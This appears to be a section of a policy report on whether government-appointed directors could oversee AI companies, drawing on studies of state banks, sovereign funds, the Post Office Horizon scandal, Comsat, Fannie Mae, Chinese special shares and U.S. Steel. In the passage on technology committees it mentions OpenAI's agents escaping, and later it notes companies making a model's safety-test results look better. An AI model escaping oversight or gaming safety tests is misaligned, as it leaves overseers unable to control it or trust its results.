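Hau and colleagues also collected about 16 later studies of bank boards, from Portugal to Ghana, and reported that the vast majority found a significant link between competence and performance, but the results in their table are more mixed. Directors' education had no clear effect on any of five measures in a study of 40 Indian banks. In a study of 20 Chinese banks, financial experience was associated with higher profits, but education and management experience were associated with lower ones. Hau and colleagues also write that three studies link political boards to worse results, but their table shows mostly unclear effects for two of these studies and gives no result for politicians for the third.

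Fernandes and Fich (2023) studied 479 American banks and separated the experience outside directors had gained at the bank itself from experience gained elsewhere. Banks whose directors had more experience at the bank did better in the crisis and needed less government rescue money. Experience from elsewhere had no clear effect. A public director with an excellent record at another organisation may therefore need several years to become useful, and a fund that replaced its representatives after each election would keep losing them at about the time they became useful.

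Two well-known studies outside the table found that expertise can do harm. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood the risks and judged that shareholders would gain from them, since a bank's owners keep the profits of a successful gamble while lenders and taxpayers share the losses.

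*Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) examines bankers on the boards of ordinary companies. After commercial bankers joined, companies borrowed more, but the extra money went mostly to firms that had good credit and few good uses for it. These loans were safe business for the banks but did little for the companies' shareholders. The bankers clearly knew enough about loans, but they also had an interest in selling them.

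The German and American results are compatible if knowledge mainly makes directors better at pursuing whatever they already want. An AI researcher on a board could use the same knowledge to show that a safety test is weak or to argue that the company can skip it.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Public funds are closer to Sanders's proposal than state-owned banks are, because they buy shares in privately managed companies. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) examined 2,662 deals that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. The seven funds that politicians helped manage made 45 percent of their investments at home, compared with 31 percent for the rest.

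Funds with politicians involved also tended to buy into industries that were already expensive. Price-to-earnings ratios in those industries were about four points higher than in the industries other funds chose, and valuations fell by a relative 4.2 percent over the following year. Funds that used outside managers bought into cheaper industries, whose valuations then rose. In the smaller group of deals involving listed companies, funds with politicians involved earned returns 16 percent lower over six months. A check using companies' operating profits instead of share prices found no significant difference.

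These measures are crude. Bernstein and colleagues knew only whether a fund had politicians in its management in 2008, and they applied that answer to deals going back more than twenty years. Most of their performance figures describe a whole industry rather than the company the fund bought. They say that they cannot establish cause.

The most relevant study for board seats is *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015). A company's share price usually rises when a large investor buys in, partly because other shareholders expect the investor to monitor the managers. Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign wealth funds with 5,975 by private financial investors. Among purchases matched by type of company and deal, the share price rose 0.5 percent around the announcement when a sovereign fund bought and 1.8 percent when a private investor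 did. The sovereign funds' companies also had weaker profitability and sales growth over the next three years.

The funds took a board seat in only 9 percent of their deals, compared with 25 percent for private investors. When a fund did take a seat, the market's reaction was worse, especially if the fund had also bought a large stake. The reaction was better for funds that were more independent of their governments, above all Norway's. Norway's fund made about 40 percent of the purchases but took no seats, so the evidence on seats comes from fewer than a hundred deals by the other funds.

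Fernandes (2011), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 8,000 firms in 58 countries. Firms in which sovereign wealth funds held larger stakes were worth more and performed better, and tests before and after large purchases gave similar results. Bortolotti and colleagues argue that a company with a new sovereign investor should be compared with a similar company that has a new private investor, not with one that has no new investor. The two findings could both be true if a sovereign fund is better for a company than no large investor but worse than a private one. The data that Fernandes used also end in 2007, so they don't show how sovereign funds' judgement held up in the financial crisis.

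Sanders wants fund representatives to put workers and public safety ahead of profit when they conflict, so he could reply to the share-price evidence that prices should rise less if investors expect this. A lower price would then show that the directors had some effect, but not whether their decisions were good for the public.

### Technology and cybersecurity experts

Research on technical directors is newer and mostly weaker. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research has classified the directors of large companies by whether their careers gave them a working understanding of digital technology. In its 2025 update, which added AI, companies with several such directors had a return on equity about 11 percentage points higher than their peers. Consultants often quote this figure, but it does not show that the directors caused the higher returns, because profitable technology companies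 find it easy to recruit people who understand technology. Return on equity also does not measure safety.

Studies of narrower tasks are more convincing. Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno (2020) studied audit committees, the groups of directors who check companies' accounts. Companies with a committee member who had worked in information technology were less likely to have to make serious corrections to their accounts later, and they reported earnings sooner. This makes sense because modern accounts depend on software.

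Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a cybersecurity breach than companies without one. The difference came mainly from new committees and faded as they got older. Companies may have set up committees because they already had security problems, or the committees may have found breaches that would otherwise have been missed. The same ambiguity would affect any count of AI incidents. If OpenAI had reported its agents' escapes sooner because a new director asked for better monitoring, its safety record would have looked worse that year.

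Which committee an expert sits on may matter as much as whether the board has an expert. In 2024, Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which sells security ratings, compared more than 4,000 companies. Companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit or risk committee had an average security rating of 700, on a scale from 250 to 900, compared with 580 for those whose expert sat on neither committee. Few companies had a cybersecurity expert, so the groups were small, and both Diligent and Bitsight profit when boards worry about security. Still, the result fits the view that a lone specialist on a board has little influence unless they sit on a committee that handles their subject.

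In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a plan to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, after concluding that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists in it.

### Telling ignorance from political pressure

Political appointees tend to know less about the industry than other directors and to have different goals. If the company does badly, either difference could be the reason.

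Cuñat and Garicano come closest to separating the effects of knowledge and political pressure, because they measured education, experience and past public office in the same chairmen. Their results are firmer for knowledge than for political pressure. Past public office is an incomplete measure of that pressure, because a chairman who never held office can still owe the job to a party.

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether politicians' funds did worse at home than abroad. Worse results at home would suggest that fund managers were under pressure to help local firms, since managers who don't understand investment should choose badly everywhere. The funds did do worse at home, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this part of the evidence as weak.

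Bortolotti and colleagues tried to determine whether sovereign funds disappoint because they meddle in companies or because they are too passive. If passivity were the cause, a board seat should help, but it seems to hurt. They did not measure what the funds' directors knew, so the result could reflect well-meaning officials who wasted the board's time or directors who acted on a minister's behalf.

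Hau and Thum measured board members' knowledge carefully, but they can't separate its effects from those of political connections because hardly anyone in their data had both. Of 137 politically connected board members, only four, about 3 percent, had ever worked in financial markets. A good law on public directors would try to appoint people like these, but four are far too few to show how such directors behave.

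### From banks to AI companies

A bank's mistakes eventually appear as losses in its accounts, and the 2008 crisis exposed them at dozens of banks within two years. An AI company, however, could take a serious risk with a model and still report record profits if nothing went wrong. A future study of AI boards would have perhaps a dozen companies to compare and no agreed measure of safety, so these older results may remain the best statistics available for some time.

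Specific experience is probably valuable on AI company boards too. Someone who has traded complex securities knows which figures a trader can make look better than they are, and someone who has built safety tests knows how a company can do the same with a model's results. But AI expertise goes out of date faster than financial expertise. Hau and Thum gave separate credit for market experience from any time since 1990, a span of 18 years. A researcher who left AI even five years ago would have missed most of what a board now has to decide about agents.

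Political pressure on AI company boards could be stronger than it was at the banks. Few German politicians probably cared which American mortgages their bank bought, but many would care whether an AI model replaces call-centre workers in their region, helps the army or answers questions about an election. The sovereign funds in these studies also bought mostly abroad, where their governments had less to gain from interfering, whereas every company in Sanders's fund would be under American jurisdiction. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the sovereign funds took board seats in 30 percent of their domestic deals but only 7 percent of their foreign ones.

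At the German state-owned banks, so few of the owners' representatives had worked in financial markets that often hardly anyone on the board could correct the others. Fund representatives at Anthropic, by contrast, would sit beside the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who knows far more about AI than most of them would. This would make shared ignorance less likely than at the banks, but it would increase the risk that the representatives accept his account because nobody else on the board could dispute it.

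## What government-appointed directors have done on other boards

Statistics on banks and funds show how companies with public directors performed, but not what those directors knew or did when something went wrong. The UK Post Office is the best-documented case because a public inquiry questioned all four of its public directors and obtained their emails. It is also relevant to AI companies because the board's worst mistake was believing what managers told it about a computer system.

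### Horizon and the government's seat

The British government owns the Post Office, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its roughly 11,500 branches. From about 2000 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay it and often prosecuted them too. Incorrect data from Horizon led to more than 900 prosecutions, according to the BBC (2024). Some subpostmasters went to prison for thefts that never happened.

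The Post Office belonged to Royal Mail until 2012, when it became a separate company with an independent board. A government unit called the Shareholder Executive chose one of its directors. UK Government Investments (UKGI), a Treasury-owned company, took over the unit's work in 2016.

| Public director | Time on the board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Susannah Storey | April 2012 to March 2014 | Civil servant |
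| Richard Callard | March 2014 to March 2018 | Chartered accountant |
| Tom Cooper | March 2018 to May 2023 | Investment banker |
| Lorna Gratton | From May 2023 | Civil servant and former management consultant |

None of the four directors had made a career in software. Cooper told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that he had run European mergers at the bank UBS. Gratton had led a government directorate for digital and technology policy, but she joined the board four years after a court began to expose the Horizon scandal.

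UK Government Investments (UKGI) said in its closing submissions to the inquiry that it does not appoint these directors for their subject knowledge. They tell the board what ministers think and tell ministers how the company is doing, while other directors are supposed to provide the expertise. But UKGI also suggested that, for some periods, nobody on the board knew enough about computing or law to question managers and advisers properly. UKGI has an interest in spreading the blame, but the background of Alice Perkins, who chaired the Post Office board from 2011 to 2015, supports the point. She had a history degree and had spent more than thirty years in the civil service. BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011* reported that she heard soon after her appointment that Fujitsu had cut corners on software quality. She told the inquiry that she did not connect this with the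 prosecutions.

### Richard Callard's four years

According to the *First Witness Statement of Richard Callard* (Callard, 2024), the Shareholder Executive asked Callard to take the board seat, for which he had not applied. He thought he was asked partly because the privatisation of Royal Mail had freed half of his time. He spent the other half on the Green Investment Bank, another state-owned company. He had never been a company director before, and the only formal training he could remember was one course. He often felt that he was "skirting over the top of all of the issues".

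When he joined, managers gave him a reassuring account of Horizon. They said Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic accountants, had investigated the system and found no systemic fault. Its interim report in July 2013 had described two bugs, but the managers said the Post Office had already compensated the subpostmasters who lost money because of them. Another 136 subpostmasters had taken complaints to a mediation scheme, in which a Post Office team of 20 investigated each case and two people from Second Sight then reviewed it.

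In his oral evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (*12 July 2024*, 2024), Callard explained why he believed the managers. He was looking for an unknown bug that directly caused a particular loss. By February 2015, people had been looking for about two and a half years and nobody had told him of one, so he concluded that no such bug existed.

Someone who had maintained a large computer system would probably have been less confident, because some faults appear only when a connection drops at the wrong moment and can leave little trace in a branch's accounts. An experienced engineer would have asked the supplier, Fujitsu, for its list of known faults instead of waiting for investigators to find a fault. That list became important evidence when the dispute reached court in 2019.

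The board had also commissioned the accounting firm Deloitte to examine Horizon, and papers emailed to the directors in April and June 2014 gave a more specific warning that remote access might be possible. If someone outside a branch could change its accounts, a shortfall did not prove that the subpostmaster had taken any money. UKGI now says the board missed a significant opportunity to order a fuller investigation. A director who had run a payments system would have wanted to know who had remote access and whether Horizon recorded each use of it.

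The inquiry's lawyer asked Callard when he had actively challenged the executives about Horizon. Callard said there must have been occasions but couldn't remember a specific one. He accepted that he probably should have asked more about the technology. He had volunteered for the board's subcommittee on Horizon, but the BBC reported that the minutes of two of its meetings in 2014 revealed a secret plan to dismiss Second Sight. Second Sight, the only outside investigators with detailed knowledge of the complaints, lost their role the following year.

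### What the directors did not see

Better questions about software might not have been enough, because managers and lawyers withheld the most damaging documents. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness was not credible, but neither Storey nor Callard saw that advice. Callard told the inquiry it was "difficult to know what to ask" because nobody had told him about expert reports from 2004 and 2006 that questioned Horizon's reliability, or about juries that had acquitted subpostmasters who blamed the system.

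Some of the gaps were visible without technical training. Callard took comfort from the law firm Cartwright King's review of past convictions, and it did not occur to him that the firm was reviewing prosecutions it had handled itself. He also relied on managers' descriptions of legal advice about Horizon instead of asking to read it. A good auditor or barrister would probably have done better on both points than a software engineer.

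Callard also led the team that advised ministers on the Post Office, which made it harder for him to be sceptical. For most of his time in that job, the team treated Horizon as a matter for the company. It gave Horizon one of the lowest scores in its risk register, which did not mention that innocent people might have been convicted. In February 2015, after MPs questioned the Post Office's chief executive, the team left the score unchanged because it had "managed to keep ministers distanced" from the dispute.

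In this case officials protected ministers by keeping them out of a problem that ministers had the power to investigate. Critics of public directors usually worry about the opposite, that politicians will interfere too much. UKGI accepts that its staff did not always give ministers balanced advice, and that concern for political presentation may have distracted staff from signs that the company was badly run.

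In 2015 a minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, asked the Post Office's new chair, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look at the complaints, and Parker hired a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, to help. Swift's report in February 2016 raised significant concerns. Parker sent the minister a reassuring letter about it but did not show the report to her or the board, because the company's lawyers had told him that the Post Office could lose its right to keep the advice confidential if he shared it. As a result, Callard, the government's appointee on the board, did not see the report, which contained much of what the directors needed to know.

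### Tom Cooper and the court case

Subpostmasters began a group lawsuit against the Post Office in April 2016. For two years the Post Office's directors heard, mostly in spoken updates, that the claim was weak. Cooper, who replaced Callard in March 2018, had no more experience of software than Callard but was much better prepared for a lawsuit. UKGI's chief lawyer had briefed him on mistakes in an earlier case involving Magnox, a nuclear company, and told him to ask for written legal advice and a plan in case the Post Office lost. A separate team in the government department was also taking over advising ministers on policy.

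The Post Office did not agree to share confidential legal papers with Cooper until June. After reading them, he doubted parts of the company's case, but its managers and outside lawyers did not want to change their strategy. In October he helped arrange a meeting with the minister that was meant to make the executives plan for defeat, but very little planning followed. The next month, Cooper asked whether the lawsuit had any bearing on past convictions, and UKGI believes he was the first to raise that connection.

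The comparison with Callard is imperfect, because by 2018 a trial was approaching and nobody could treat Horizon as a minor problem. Even so, it suggests that the right documents and a good briefing can make a generalist more useful. It also shows how little one director may achieve, since the government owned every share in the Post Office and its director still could not persuade the company to prepare for losing the trial.

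In March 2019 the judge ruled for the subpostmasters on the meaning of their contracts and severely criticised the Post Office. The board then considered asking him to step down for apparent bias. Cooper attended the discussion, but government lawyers had advised him not to take part in the decision, because the state should not appear to be attacking a judge. The board decided to apply without Cooper's vote, and the application failed. Cooper then played a leading part in replacing the company's lawyers, and the Post Office settled the case that December.

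### The inquiry's findings and the reforms

The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in his first volume that people at the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). That volume mainly concerns the victims' suffering and compensation. In July 2026, the five remaining volumes, which will cover the board's decisions, were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The criticisms of Callard and his colleagues therefore rest on evidence and admissions rather than the inquiry's findings.

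Sandra Dawson and Katy Steward, the inquiry's experts on corporate governance, took a more complicated view of expertise than UKGI did. According to a summary by The Post Office Project, a group of legal academics, they thought many people at the top lacked relevant experience, even though the Post Office had commissioned plenty of specialist advice. This fits what happened to the Deloitte papers, where someone needed to see why remote access mattered and insist on an answer. Consultants can't easily replace a director who can do that, because somebody has to understand what they have written.

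UKGI has since expanded its training for public directors and usually places them on the board of a simpler company first. It tells them to step in when they see warning signs, even if the company regards the matter as its own business. It also monitors whether a board can question managers on technical subjects, and can ask for a temporary specialist adviser if the board can't. But 23 of UKGI's 43 most senior people come from investment banking.

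At UKGI's suggestion, the Post Office also put two serving subpostmasters on its board. This may be the most useful change. A subpostmaster who has seen an unexplained shortfall in Horizon knows something about the system that ministers and bankers don't. Someone who has used an AI company's agents at work every day could contribute similarly on its board, although they could not tell whether a safety test was any good.

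### Presidential directors at Comsat

The United States has also given its president the right to appoint directors of private companies. Congress created Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite network. It had private shareholders, but the president chose three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

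The three presidential directors on the first full board, in 1964, were Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors; George Meany, the head of the country's main labour federation; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Their appointment gave business, workers and education a voice, an idea similar to Sanders's, but none of the three was an engineer. Donner had risen through General Motors' finance department, Meany had started out as a plumber, and Kerr was an economist.

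The presidential directors had one vote each and no special veto. The government's technical influence came instead from NASA, which launched the satellites and gave technical advice, and from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had to approve the main features of the network.

Comsat's most important early decision was where to put its satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so three of them can cover most of the world. But the distance delays telephone calls by about a quarter of a second each way, and many engineers preferred a larger fleet in lower orbits. Comsat tested the high orbit in 1965 with a satellite called Early Bird. Callers tolerated the delay, and the company built its network around the high orbit. Historians usually credit Comsat's president, the aerospace engineer Joseph Charyk, and the Hughes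 Aircraft engineers who built Early Bird, rather than the directors appointed by the US president.

Many members of Congress had worried more about AT&T than about engineering. AT&T owned 29 percent of Comsat, as well as undersea telephone cables that satellites might make less valuable. Here, too, the regulator seems to have mattered more than the public directors. AT&T sold its shares in 1973, after the FCC pressed for the two companies to separate.

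Comsat's satellite network covered the world in time to broadcast the first Moon landing in 1969, so its generalist directors did no obvious harm. But they served beside executives who understood satellites, and two federal agencies checked the company's work. A fund representative at an AI company would also serve beside technical experts, but would not have comparable government oversight without a strong regulator. The seats filled by the president lasted until 2000, when Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of Comsat.

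### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders came to own them. For years the president appointed five of the 18 directors at each company, and shareholders elected the other 13.

The law set more detailed requirements for these presidential directors than the Sanders bill does for fund representatives. At each company, at least one had to come from home building, one from mortgage lending and one from real estate. Another had to have represented consumers or communities, or have spent a career housing low-income people. These rules brought some knowledge of housing to the boards, but they also reserved three seats for industries that gain when more people borrow to buy homes. A law that reserved AI board seats for people with "industry experience"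 could have the same weakness.

None of the reserved seats required knowledge of accounting or derivatives, the areas where the companies' problems began. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, in this case mostly interest rates. Freddie Mac announced in 2003 that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion, much of it to make its earnings look steadier than they were. Fannie Mae later reduced its reported past profits by $6.3 billion. Presidential directors sat on both boards during this period, along with a larger number of elected directors.

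Freddie Mac's presidentially appointed directors served one-year terms. In its 2003 report on the company's accounting, Freddie Mac's regulator concluded that they left too soon to play a meaningful role, after little more than a year on average. Rahm Emanuel, a former adviser to President Clinton who joined the board in 2000, sat on none of its working committees, according to a 2009 Chicago Tribune investigation. The company's finances were so complicated that a director outside the committees would have had little chance of finding the accounting problem, even if they had known what to look for.

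The Bush administration stopped filling the presidentially appointed seats on the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2004, and Congress abolished the seats in July 2008. Over those four years, both companies took on many more risky mortgages. The government seized control of them in September 2008 and eventually put about $190 billion into them. The boards therefore had no presidential directors when the companies collapsed, and their elected members, several of whom had long careers in finance, did not prevent the collapse.

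The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that a public director with a short term and no committee work is of little use. This is a better lesson to draw about public directors than the common warning against mixing public and private purposes. Having government-appointed directors on the two boards may also have strengthened investors' expectation of a government rescue.

### China's special management shares

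The president's appointees at Comsat and the mortgage companies seem to have had little influence. The Chinese government designed a small shareholding, called a "special management share", to give it a great deal of influence. The share is usually a stake of about 1 percent in a media or internet business and comes with rights over the business's decisions. The Communist Party endorsed these shares for state media in 2013, and officials later extended them to private internet companies.

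In April 2021 a state-backed company paid 2 million yuan, or about $300,000, for 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing, which held licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps. ByteDance owns Douyin, China's version of TikTok, and is one of the country's leading AI developers. The buyer was partly owned by a fund that China's internet regulator had set up. The buyer appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, an official who had worked on online opinion at the regulator.

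Wu had no known engineering background, but he was well qualified for the seat's purpose. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave him a say in strategy, investments and top executives' pay. It also let him appoint the chief editor, who oversees censorship, and lead a committee on "content safety". A similar state-backed firm had bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. Weibo described comparable rights in its filings to American regulators. The firm could appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

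These rights are well documented, but there is much less evidence of how officials have used them. No public record shows Wu ordering ByteDance to remove a particular video or change an algorithm, and the company does not publish the subsidiary's board minutes. The seat may still influence decisions, because managers who know that an official can veto their proposals may never propose anything the official would reject.

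The Chinese government could already control content without the seat. In 2018, three years before Wu's appointment, regulators made ByteDance close a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly for content that conflicted with "socialist core values", and the company said it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A director also lets officials learn about a product while the company is still planning it. American supporters of public directors hope to use the same advantage for safety.

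ByteDance says that the Chinese subsidiary needed the arrangement to get a news licence and that the state's director has no role in TikTok outside China. Even if that account is complete, the case gives some support to Sacks's fear of a government that "curates reality". But the arrangement depends on rights over content that an ordinary public director would not have, and on a legal system in which a company can't realistically challenge the state. An American law could forbid public directors from giving instructions about a model's answers to users, and a company could go to court if they did.

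### The U.S. Steel golden share

The American government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company for about $14 billion. President Trump had made the share a condition of approving the purchase. It pays no dividend, but it lets Trump, while he is president, appoint one of U.S. Steel's independent directors. After he leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over this power.

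The share's vetoes matter more than the board seat. Without the government's written consent, U.S. Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or cut Nippon Steel's promised investment. The share also restricts closing or idling the company's American plants.

The government used this power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. It planned to keep paying the roughly 800 workers, which might have let it argue that the plant was not closing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him the government would not allow the halt, according to the Wall Street Journal. Later that month U.S. Steel announced that it would keep processing slabs.

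The matter did not require a board vote. Published accounts do not mention any role for a government-appointed director, and Lutnick did not have to persuade the other directors. He also did not need to know how to run a steel mill, because the agreement described the decisions that required consent, and a plant closure is easy to recognise. A veto over unsafe AI models would be much harder to use, because officials would first have to work out whether a model was unsafe.

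R Street called the plant unprofitable, but the later evidence is mixed. In December 2025 U.S. Steel said it would restart a blast furnace there that had been idle since 2023, citing higher demand from customers. Tariffs on foreign steel had helped create that demand, and a company whose owner needs the government's goodwill has reason to describe such a decision as commercial. It is therefore hard to tell whether Lutnick prevented a mistake or added to the company's losses.

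### Nvidia's board in November 2026

A government may not need even a golden share if a company depends on it in other ways. The US government has no seat on Nvidia's board, but Nvidia needs federal permission to sell its most advanced AI chips in China.

Nvidia's chair said that the board "does not intend" to bring Jensen Huang back, but the directors changed their minds within days (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day. Trump appeared to reveal the decision to a television reporter just before the company announced it (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

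Trump may have been more directly involved. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, cited a Semafor report in which one unnamed source said Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The White House communications director said openly that Trump was "totally involved". In its announcement, Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said this input had made the board confident that Huang posed no risk to national security.

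The directors had other reasons to want Huang back. He co-founded the company and led it to dominate its market, and its shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the announcement. A board that thought only about shareholders might have made the same choice without a call from the president. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) nevertheless quoted a governance expert who thought the decision showed a "lack of courage".

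On national security, Nvidia's directors had to rely on people who knew more than they did and wanted a particular answer, much as the Post Office's directors had with Horizon. They could not inspect the government's intelligence themselves, however well they understood chips. Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and no security risk in his return, but federal investigations into Nvidia's business and the alleged Chinese operation were continuing.

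A public director with a security clearance might have been able to examine that evidence and tell the other directors how strong it was. But if Trump had chosen that director and could dismiss them, the others would have had good reason to doubt an assurance that matched what he wanted. The director would at least have had to vote and would have owed the company a fiduciary duty, whereas Trump could press for a decision with neither obligation.

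## Governments' record in technology, cybersecurity and AI oversight

A failed government computer system is evidence of officials' technical ignorance only if that ignorance caused the failure. People who doubt that government-appointed directors could help run an AI company often cite the many such failures, including the Post Office's trust in Horizon. But purchasing rules, politics or a shortage of money can ruin a project even when its staff know exactly what is wrong with it, and private companies full of good engineers have had similar disasters.

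### HealthCare.gov

On October 1, 2013, the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Six people managed to enrol on the first day, according to official notes that a House committee released. About 27,000 had enrolled by the end of the month.

The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, knew a lot about health insurance but little about building a website for millions of consumers. It divided the work among 33 companies under 60 contracts and tried to coordinate them itself. It chose the main builder, CGI Federal, from a list of suppliers it had approved in 2007, three years before Congress passed the health law.

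Politics made it harder to build HealthCare.gov. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that officials had held back rules the programmers needed until after the 2012 election because they feared Republicans would attack them. Congress refused requests for more money. Shortly before the launch, the site crashed in a test with a few hundred simulated users, but officials opened it on schedule anyway.

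The health department's inspector general, in a 2016 case study, considered the lack of clear leadership the most serious mistake in the launch of HealthCare.gov. Nobody had both the knowledge to see how bad the site was and the authority to postpone the launch. An experienced software engineer would have understood the crash at once, but would still have had to persuade the White House to delay the president's most important domestic programme.

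The rescue of HealthCare.gov is good evidence that technical knowledge mattered. In October the White House brought in a small group of outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson from Google. They first installed monitoring tools, because the people running the site had largely been unable to see which parts were failing. By December 1 the site could handle 50,000 users at once, and by the following April about 5.4 million people had used it to choose a plan. Most of the contractors and all of the purchasing rules stayed the same. But the engineers also had the president's backing and direct access to the machines, so their skill was not the only reason the rescue worked.

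### The theft of personnel records

In 2014 and 2015, hackers whom American officials linked to China copied records on about 22 million people from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management. The stolen data included 5.6 million people's fingerprints and the forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their debts, drug use and foreign contacts.

The agency's inspector general had reported weak security since 2007. In November 2014, it found that 11 of the agency's 47 major computer systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The director, Katherine Archuleta, kept them running and later told Congress that she did so because other services depended on them. Archuleta had been the political director of Obama's 2012 campaign and had no background in computer security.

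The hackers had logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. A second proof of identity at login, such as a smart card, would probably have stopped or at least slowed them. Presidential policy had called for such cards since 2004, but the agency had not enforced their use on its main systems.

Archuleta told Congress that some of those systems were too old for the agency to encrypt their data. Andy Ozment, a homeland security official, pointed out at the same hearing that encryption would not have helped in this case because the intruders had valid credentials. So age and underfunding explain part of the weakness but not the missing cards. The agency employed people who understood the problem, but a leader without their knowledge had to decide how much weight to give their advice. A company director is in much the same position when reviewing an internal audit.

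### Old federal systems and private failures

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put both IT projects and cybersecurity on its most recent list of high-risk government activities, in February 2025. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, about 80 percent of it to run and maintain existing systems.

In July 2025 the GAO examined 11 of the old federal systems most in need of replacement. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. Agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems that the GAO had singled out in 2019. The engineers who maintain such systems usually know about these problems. But Congress provides money a year at a time, which suits repairs better than a five-year replacement, and an official who starts a replacement has often left before it works.

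Private companies make the same kinds of mistakes. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw in widely used web software that the government's computer emergency team had warned about two months earlier. Equifax's security staff passed on the warning, but nobody fixed the affected system. The tool that should have detected data leaving was disabled because a digital certificate had expired.

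The British bank TSB had a failure much like HealthCare.gov's, although ministers had not appointed its directors and it was not subject to federal purchasing rules. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers to a new computer platform over a weekend, and as many as 1.9 million of them could not get into their accounts. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, found that the bank's board had not asked enough questions about whether the platform was ready.

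Government staff are sometimes better at this work than their suppliers. In June 2023, security analysts at the US State Department noticed strange activity in the department's email, which Microsoft ran. They had paid extra for detailed logs and written their own alert to search them. The alert exposed an intrusion that Microsoft had not known about. Chinese hackers had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read about 60,000 of the department's emails. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major attacks, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

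The Trump administration dismissed that panel's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese campaign against telephone companies. The government lost a proven investigative team whose expertise nobody had questioned.

### NIST's encryption standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has perhaps the best technical record of any government body relevant to AI. Much of the world follows its standards when encrypting bank payments, messages and stored files.

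NIST usually chooses cryptographic standards through open contests. In 1997 it asked for a new cipher, and cryptographers from a dozen countries submitted 15 designs and spent three years attacking one another's. NIST chose one by two Belgians and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Nobody has since found a practical way to break the full cipher. NIST's staff could run the contest without knowing more than every cryptographer in the world, because they needed only to set a fair test and understand the results well enough to judge who had won.

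NIST did worse when it relied on the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose certain constants in the design could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST left the standard in place until 2013, when leaked NSA documents brought the suspicion to wide public attention, and then withdrew it.

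An outside review in 2014 recommended that NIST build up its own cryptographic expertise and stop deferring to the NSA. NIST had staff who could follow the mathematics of the warning, but they trusted the NSA, which was better informed and whose other job was to read encrypted messages. A company director might similarly trust a brilliant engineer whose bonus depends on the launch.

In 2016 NIST returned to open contests to find encryption that future quantum computers could not break. Outsiders broke some strong candidates, including SIKE, which two researchers in Belgium broke in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary processor. NIST published the first three standards from the contest in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

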